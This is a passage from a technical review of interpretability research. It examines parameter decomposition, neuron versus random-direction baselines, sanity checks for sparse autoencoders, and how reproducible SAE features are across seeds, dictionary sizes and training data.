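The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's loss is 2.71, and keeping only the subcomponents marked important raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached that level after about 8% to 12% of its training. The search for harmful removals finds ones that produce a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. A divergence of 25 means that some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal in combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such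 removals may not be desirable.

VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way. This advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objectives, although VPD held up better when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained on.

The announcement of the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Shi and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the models with large public collections of SAEs are one to three orders of magnitude bigger and that no third party has audited the method. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, provides some informal evidence. Its results improved immediately when training went through the single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.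 This suggests that the label was meaningful, but it is one exploratory case.

### Whether the weights have one decomposition

A split of the weights can be ambiguous even when it is exact. Take the identity matrix in two dimensions:

| Axes | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 1) |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5) |

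Here a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix, and the pieces in either line add up to the identity. If every input needs both dimensions, each of SPD's losses is the same for both lines. The 50 subcomponents of the outgoing matrix are ambiguous in the same way, and Bushnaq and colleagues state that they need not align with any particular basis. This ambiguity does little harm if one notices that the pieces always work together and treats them as a single component. In a language model, a clustering method has to find these groups.

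The opposite problem is that a decomposition can merge mechanisms that never work together. Two mechanisms that write to the same direction can merge into one subcomponent of rank one, since *uv*₁ᵀ + *uv*₂ᵀ = *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ. If no input uses both, merging them doesn't change the average number of important subcomponents. VPD's penalty on frequent use favours keeping them separate. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty partly because they had seen subcomponents that served two unrelated purposes, and they say they are not confident that it is the best choice.

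The coloured shapes show how much the choice of decomposition can still depend on the data. Suppose the activation vector is the sum of a colour direction (red or blue) and a shape direction (square or circle), each with strength 1, and all four directions are perpendicular. The next layer has two outputs, one for "red" and one for "square". The natural split has one subcomponent for each output. In a second split, one subcomponent reads "square" and sends 1 to both outputs for a square, and another reads "red minus square" and corrects the first output, by −1 for a blue square and by 1 for a red circle. A third split uses subcomponents that read "red" and "red minus square". The table lists how many subcomponents each object needs.

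| Subcomponents read | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "square" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Square" and "red minus square" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Red" and "red minus square" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All three splits add up to the same weights and still work after any permitted removal. If the objects are equally common, each split needs one subcomponent on average. Each subcomponent is then important on half of the inputs, so the penalty on frequent use doesn't distinguish the splits either. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, "red minus square" is almost never zero on a red square. The splits that use it then need 1.25 subcomponents on average, so the natural split scores best.

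A split by whole objects is impossible with these activation vectors. The vector for a red square equals red circle plus blue square minus blue circle, so a subcomponent that is zero on the other three objects is also zero on the red square. The split becomes possible if each object has its own neuron, which arranges the objects in the tetrahedron from the counting arguments. If the next layer computes "red" and "square" as before, one subcomponent can handle the red square, another the blue square and a third the red circle, while the blue circle needs none. This split averages 0.75 active subcomponents per object, against 1 for the split by attributes, so SPD's minimality loss would favour it even though the next layer's outputs are colour and shape.

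## Measurements of neurons, rotated axes and random directions

Even without a known answer, researchers can test a proposed basis for a full-sized model, usually by comparing it with randomly rotated axes or random directions. They judge interpretability by eye, against labelled concepts or with an automatic score, and the results have depended heavily on the method used.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

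In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions. Using networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs, they collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron. Such images tend to have something in common, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the neuron represented it. Szegedy and colleagues then picked a random direction *v* in the same layer and collected the images whose activation vectors *a* had the largest dot products *v*·*a*. These images also seemed to have something in common, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes were no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents.

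Bau and colleagues (2017) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each of the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its marked regions and the concept's labelled regions exceeded 4% of their combined area. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the new axes detected about 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though the rotated layer contained the same information.

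Both results can be right, because many directions can pass the 2013 test without passing the 2017 one. A direction passes the 2013 test if a handful of images share something, and the viewer decides what that is after seeing them. The 2017 test uses a list of concepts fixed beforehand, and a direction loses credit for every labelled region it misses.

### Why the strongest examples look alike

A random direction can easily seem meaningful. Suppose a dataset has 100 kinds of image, with 500 of each, and the kinds' average activations along a random direction have twice the standard deviation of the activations within a kind. The highest average is then typically about 5 within-kind standard deviations above the overall mean, and the second highest about 4.3. As a result, seven or eight of the nine images with the strongest activations come from the kind with the highest average.

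Someone who saw only those nine images would confidently name the direction after that kind. But about half of the 100 kinds have above-average activations along it, so the name describes very little of what the direction measures. Another random direction would probably have a different top kind and get a different name. A layer therefore has a huge number of directions with readable labels, so a readable label is only weak evidence that a direction belongs to a special basis.

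### Special axes that differ between networks

Even if a network's neuron axes are special, another network trained on the same task may have different ones. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), Brown, Vyas and Bansal first confirmed that a nonlinear network cannot undo an arbitrary rotation of a layer. They then compared the bases of networks they had trained with the same settings from different seeds. Even wide networks did not converge on one basis. The bases became significantly more similar when the networks shared a few identical, frozen early layers, which suggests that a layer's axes depend partly on what the earlier layers learned.

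Brown and colleagues also studied linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights. Other researchers had used it to measure how similar two networks' bases are. Connectivity improved with width, but the similarity of the bases did not explain the improvement. Brown and colleagues' results are consistent with *Network Dissection*, because the neuron axes can be better than random axes in each network without being the same in every network.

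The residual stream of a transformer has special axes of a different kind, the few dozen coordinates with extreme values that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found. To detect such axes without interpreting them, they used kurtosis, which for coordinates with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Kurtosis is close to 3 in a random basis. If one of 1,280 coordinates contains half of a vector's squared length, kurtosis is about 320, and a random rotation reduces it to about 3. The measure clearly distinguishes the stream's axes from rotated ones. They attributed the special axes to the Adam optimiser after ruling out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

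### Directions that score better than neurons

Neurons may be more interpretable than random directions but less interpretable than carefully chosen ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) measured this by automating an earlier experiment on people that had cost $12,000. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then guessed which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed by another network. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's in the early layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, with an AUROC of up to 0.71.

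They then scored any direction by the average similarity of its five most activating images. In an early layer with 256 neurons, the best directions came from K-means, a method that sorts the activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored higher than the neurons and than directions from PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. The SAE did better than the neurons, but its best average was −0.0188, against −0.0159 for K-means. (The units are arbitrary, and higher is better.)

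This ranking partly reflects how the score works. Images near a cluster's centre have similar activation vectors, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike, so K-means optimises something close to what the score measures. Dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 directions scored about equally well, so the score can't be used to choose the number of clusters.

In a more informative test, Klindt and colleagues moved gradually from one cluster centre to another and scored the points in between. The score fell sharply between the centres, so each centre is a local peak, which gives a reason to prefer it to nearby directions. They also repeated the guessing task with images from the middle of the activation range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and clusters, but clusters still did better, so their advantage isn't limited to the strongest examples. The advantage was largest when the researchers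 judged similarity by average colour and smallest when they judged it by object category. Clusters also did better than single neurons in recordings from macaque visual cortex.

However, clusters already scored higher than neurons in untrained networks. Photographs themselves have a lot of structure, and a network with random weights preserves some of it. The gap therefore can't come entirely from what the network learned.

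People's expectations can also bias these comparisons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for seven visual attributes, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and red, in the first two layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. They found all seven in both layers among 16 ICA directions, but only five in the first layer and six in the second among 16 PCA directions. However, they took the list of attributes from an earlier study of individual neurons, and they warn that viewers are more likely to notice attributes they already expect. ICA also recovered all three attributes of an artificial set of edge filters, while PCA missed one. This is better evidence for ICA because the answer was known, though the case was very simple.

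### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an SAE's success depends on what it learns. They began with artificial activation vectors in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 planted features with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

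They then turned to language models, mainly to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
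- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They used four kinds of measurement. Explained variance measures reconstruction accuracy. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a latent from up to 15 of the texts that activate it most, and another model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Sparse probing picks the latents that best separate examples of a concept from other examples, then trains a classifier on those latents. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

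The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The sparse probing classifiers use either one latent or five, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
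| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

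### How random the baselines are

*Sanity Checks* overstates its results when it describes the baselines as matching fully trained SAEs. The closest results on probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE on probing with one latent but is far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing, but its probing error with five latents is 28%, compared with 15% for the fully trained SAE. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

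The soft-frozen directions are also not completely random, because each can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which is the limit set by a cosine of 0.8. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in size. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their cosine is 0.6, which is a substantial match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent starts close enough to a given feature to align with it fully is below 10^−315, but a latent may not need full alignment to be useful.

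Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder. The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a high score for an SAE with nearly random decoder directions is not so surprising. The frozen encoder is the fairer test of this score, and the score fell in that baseline.

An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its best latent predicted concepts no better than chance, but its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.554 on Gemma is therefore close to failure, although the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is clearly better.

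These points weaken the comparison but don't make the tests reliable. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, so that a direction could turn at most 18 degrees, the editing score was still 0.681 and the one-latent probing score 0.637. Within that limit, a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it. An SAE can evidently do fairly well on these tests with directions that are mostly random.

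The size of the dictionary helps explain this. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.09. If the activations varied mainly within 50 dimensions and the random directions lay there too, the best cosine would be about 0.55. The random directions in the table's frozen decoder have the same covariance as real activations, which makes close matches more likely. That decoder explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for directions spread evenly over the whole space.

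Another control is a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs for such models often get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers, across many sizes of the Pythia models. This is plausible because even a random transformer passes on information about the current word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label. The paper recommends measuring how abstract the latents are and routinely comparing results against random networks.

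### Tests that discriminate better

A description that is too broad can still score well on the usual interpretability test, because the negative examples are too easy to rule out. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activate a latent and 50 random texts that don't. If the latent responds to contracts, the description "legal language" will separate the two groups almost perfectly, because few random texts concern the law. Negative examples such as court judgments that don't activate the latent would test the description better.

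In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test for image models. They match each concept that people have labelled, such as "striped belly" in photographs of birds, to a small group of latents. They add latents one at a time, choosing each to cover examples that the group still misses, and stop when the match no longer improves. Since a larger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

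They then check the match with pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. If the belly changes from solid to striped, at least one latent in the "striped" group should switch on, and the group for "solid" should switch off. A latent that responds only to a background common in photographs of striped birds would fail this test. In their sanity checks, the matching score and this perturbation score were the only measures that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but could respond less accurately to the changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. Because the method requires human labels, it can't measure how well a dictionary captures unlabeled variables.

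*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. Sparse probing with one latent, as in the table, was so noisy that two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to mean much. A version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004 and was the most reliable test overall, but it was still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. On artificial data with planted features, sparse probing scores did track how well an SAE had recovered the features, but accuracy was already above 0.99 for SAEs whose average cosine with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Dictionaries with similar probing scores can therefore differ greatly.

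Two other tests in the set, which delete latents and measure the effect on probes, were worse. At some settings, their scores fell as SAEs trained longer. One of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked an artificial SAE built to match the planted features perfectly below 11 of 35 trained ones.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE may learn the right direction in its decoder while the matching encoder entry almost never activates, because other latents are selected as the few active ones. A high cosine similarity with the right direction is then weak evidence of what the latent does. Across the two SAEs the paper examines, cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with how specifically deleting a latent affected its intended target, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable.

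## Measurements of learned dictionaries across seeds, sizes and datasets

Researchers train several SAEs on the same layer and compare them, because testing one SAE can't show whether another with different latents would do equally well. If the activation vectors determine one dictionary and training finds it, a new seed should change only the order of the latents. A larger dictionary or a new set of texts may add or remove latents, but the features that both dictionaries have room for should stay the same.

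### Matching latents

An SAE's latents come in an arbitrary order, so comparing two SAEs begins with pairing their latents. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two latents by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions. Some also compare the encoder weights, or correlate the latents' activations over many texts.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents may then share a counterpart. One-to-one assignment prevents this, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the choice makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two rules agreed on about 98% of the latents that either one matched.

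The threshold matters more. Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. Suppose one dictionary has perpendicular directions for "red" and "square", and another has a "red square" latent halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.707, so it matches either one. A dictionary of whole objects can therefore seem to agree with a dictionary of attributes. A threshold of 0.9 would reject both matches.

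Matches at 0.7 are unlikely to be due to chance alone, because even a large random dictionary seldom contains a vector that close to a given feature. Such matches show that two dictionaries share something, but it may be less than a whole feature.

### Different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. A latent counted as shared if it was matched to the same latent in the other SAE by both its encoder weights and its decoder direction, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

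The other latents, called orphans, are often interpretable. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses interpretable features.

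Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same layer of Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

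Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable latents. Deleting some stable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensated for the lower activity of unstable latents, so rarity alone does not explain their smaller effect.

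These results partly fit the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which allows disagreement on rare features. Suppose that 38% of an SAE's latents appear in every run, and that each run draws the rest at random from a pool of rarer features. A pool of about 290,000 features, a plausible number for a language model, would reproduce both the 42% and the 35% in the Pythia experiments. Low agreement between two SAEs is therefore consistent with one long list of features, although other explanations fit the same numbers.

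The type of SAE also makes a large difference. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2, including those for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
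| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same accuracy, but the ReLU SAE is much more stable, though it uses almost three times as many active latents. The trade-off between stability and accuracy that Gerasimov and colleagues describe therefore doesn't explain this difference in stability, but the L1 penalty may. TopK training doesn't distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with *k* active latents, while the L1 penalty is lowest for the one with the smallest total activation. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier reports that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. The choice of SAE helps explain this too, since those SAEs used ReLU, and they were also smaller.

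### Different sizes

A larger SAE has room for latents that a smaller one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) sorts the larger SAE's latents by *stitching*, which means inserting them into the smaller SAE. Suppose an activation vector is *u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors for "red" and "square", and the smaller SAE has only a "red" latent. Its reconstruction is *u*, with a squared error of 1. Inserting a "square" latent reduces the error to 0, so it is a *novel latent*. Inserting a second "red" latent instead changes the reconstruction to 2*u* and increases the error to 2, so it is a *reconstruction latent*, which can replace the existing "red" latent but adds nothing new.

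Novel latents show that the smaller SAE is incomplete, but there could still be one correct dictionary, of which the larger SAE has found more. Leask's other technique, the *meta-SAE*, challenges that idea more strongly. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. If it can rebuild a "red square" direction from "red" and "square", then "red square" is not an indivisible unit. Leask found that latents often decomposed this way, into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. The paper concludes that SAEs do not find a unique and complete list of atomic features, and suggests that researchers who keep using them choose a size that suits the task.

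*Feature splitting* also casts doubt on the idea of a single correct dictionary. In larger SAEs, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. For example, latents for "algebra", "geometry" and "statistics" might replace one for "mathematics". If splitting continued indefinitely, each SAE size would divide concepts at a different level of detail, and no size would be the right one.

Peng and colleagues predicted instead that common features would remain in every larger SAE, and tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model converts a text into one vector, here with 3,072 and 4,096 entries respectively. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the number of latents from 512 to 131,072. When they compared latents by direction, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents in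 the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. When they compared activations, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Larger SAEs had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a growing number of narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters only became narrower as their number increased.

Some broad features did disappear, but they came back in larger SAEs. The table covers one latent from each size of SAE that responds to the prefix "a" in the Gemini model. It gives the percentage of examples with each longer prefix that activate that latent.

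| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the missing cases, and each contains some of the general "a" direction. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. So this feature splitting seems to come more from too tight a limit on active latents than from the size of the dictionary.

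The same example shows a weakness of matching latents by direction. The "a" latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the largest SAE, so the two easily pass the 0.7 threshold. Yet the smaller SAE's latent is inactive on most "ab", "ap" and "as" examples. Requiring similar activations would detect the difference.

Leask rebuilds the latents of a larger SAE from those of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing the latents of smaller SAEs as mixtures of latents in the largest. Because they use the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, their analysis can't show that those latents are indivisible.

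The angles between related latents are better evidence. If the latents for "ab" and "ap" each contain 0.35 of the same "a" direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is about 0.12. Among the Gemini latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The largest SAE seems to have separated out what these latents shared. Training a meta-SAE on its decoder would test more directly whether its latents can be divided further.

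### Different texts and more of them

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on five different sets of text: the whole collection, the part based on Wikipedia, a part without Wikipedia, and two random parts. Between pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents each, 26% to 59% of latents had matches. Features that were common in both training sets were more likely to match, as their theory predicts.

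Some of these training sets overlap, which could inflate the agreement. Principal components computed from the same sets matched much less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so overlap alone does not explain the result. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because when several of them have nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them a long way.

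The two embedding models also had some features in common. Their directions lie in different spaces, so only the activations can be compared. About 11,000 of the 131,072 Gemini latents, or 8%, had a Nemotron counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, the number rose to 27,000, or 21%. The matches included specific topics, such as mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities.

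More training data makes dictionaries more alike, even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used, 2% of latents in BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% after 5 million tokens to 47% after 50 million. Reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to the reference SAE's.

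A latent passes a looser test if its encoder and decoder both match it to the same latent in the other dictionary, however dissimilar the two latents are. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK latents passed. But in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both from ReLU SAEs, the two latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. If the runs had the same starting weights, some of the agreement may come from those weights rather than from training.

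Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow. One condition is that all the best dictionaries are the same up to reordering, and more data can't make that true. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining instability.

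### Why the percentages differ

The table collects the main results at a cosine threshold of 0.7. All of these SAEs used TopK.

| Study | What differed between SAEs | Model | Number of latents | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% on average |
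| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | Two embedding models | 16,384 | 26–59% |
| Peng and colleagues | Size | Two embedding models | 4,096, against five larger SAEs | 69–73% |

The last row's figure is much higher than those in the first two, but it comes from an easier test. The 72.6% of Gemini latents that persist number about 2,970, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. Two runs at the largest size could agree on all of these and differ on most of the rest. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is a share of all the latents in a large dictionary, including the rare ones. With 16,384 latents, SAEs for the embedding models agree less between training sets than SAEs for GPT-2 agree between seeds, but changing the texts is a bigger change than changing the seed.

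Matching rules explain some of the differences between these figures. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and the decoder to agree, while the other studies in the table compare only decoder directions. Requiring one-to-one matches seems to make little difference. When Peng and colleagues counted only pairs in which neither latent had any other match, the agreement between training sets was still 25–57%.

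Raising *k*, the limit on active latents, has opposite effects on the two kinds of stability. In GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. In the embedding models, a higher *k* restored broad features that had disappeared from smaller SAEs. These results are compatible because a higher *k* leaves room for separate parent and child latents but also allows more ways to divide up whatever remains.

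The type of model may matter too. SAEs for GPT-2 process one vector per token, and many of their unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation. Embedding models represent whole texts and may discard much of this detail. Comparing seeds at a fixed size on an embedding model would help test this explanation. So would repeating Peng and colleagues' size and dataset comparisons on residual streams, which they suggest as a next step.

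### A fixed plane with free axes

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the SAE's training loss, which has many local optima where different runs can get stuck. But runs could disagree even if they all reached the lowest possible loss, because several dictionaries may achieve it.

Suppose some activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Any two of them that are not parallel determine the plane of the circle. An SAE can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with three latents at 120 degrees to each other, at most two of them active at a time. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees keeps the reconstruction exact, and by symmetry the average number of active latents and the average L1 penalty stay the same. But each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old ones, so none counts as a match. If the rotation were random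 in each run, two runs would have no latents in common 24% of the time, even though the latents in both span the right plane.

To test for this, researchers can compare subspaces instead of latents. Let the columns of a matrix *U* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and let *R* be any rotation within it. Then

(*UR*)(*UR*)ᵀ = *URR*ᵀ*U*ᵀ = *UU*ᵀ.

The matrix *UU*ᵀ, which projects vectors onto the subspace, is the same whichever axes a run has chosen.

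Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and made each data point by adding eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The latents for the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, the same rate at which two random directions in a plane fall within the matching angle of each other. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries does not apply because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition.

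Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents contains those of other runs almost as well as it contains that run's own. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked nearly as well on other runs.

However, this subspace is large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would, on average, capture 60% of a vector's squared length, so the overlap is less striking than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that free axes may not account for every unstable latent.

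### Curved concepts

Axes can also be arbitrary because many concepts vary along a scale or a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. The days lie around a loop, and the colours form a curved surface with dimensions for hue and lightness. These shapes are called *concept manifolds*. The model appears to use them, since gradually moving an activation vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

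An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains it and all help to describe every point, or the latents can tile the manifold, each active only in a certain region. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to produce an inefficient mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. In tests with artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, SAEs with four active latents came closest to using a small spanning group. With more active latents, many of those active for each point were redundant.

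Dictionaries trained from different seeds may therefore divide the same curve at different points. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for unstable latents and propose interpreting latents in groups. Their method groups latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On the artificial data, these groups matched the planted manifolds even when no individual latent did.

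If this is right, each manifold or subspace in the layer is like one of the independent blocks from the counting arguments. It has several equally accurate descriptions, and the seed helps determine which one a run produces. But these descriptions may not all be equally meaningful. In GPT-2, perfect interpretability scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

### Training SAEs to agree

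Some researchers see instability as a defect to fix. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes that consistency be measured routinely, using the average similarity of matched latents from independent runs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached 0.80 on this measure. This is compatible with the lower percentages from other studies. For example, if 70% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.33, the average would also be 0.80.

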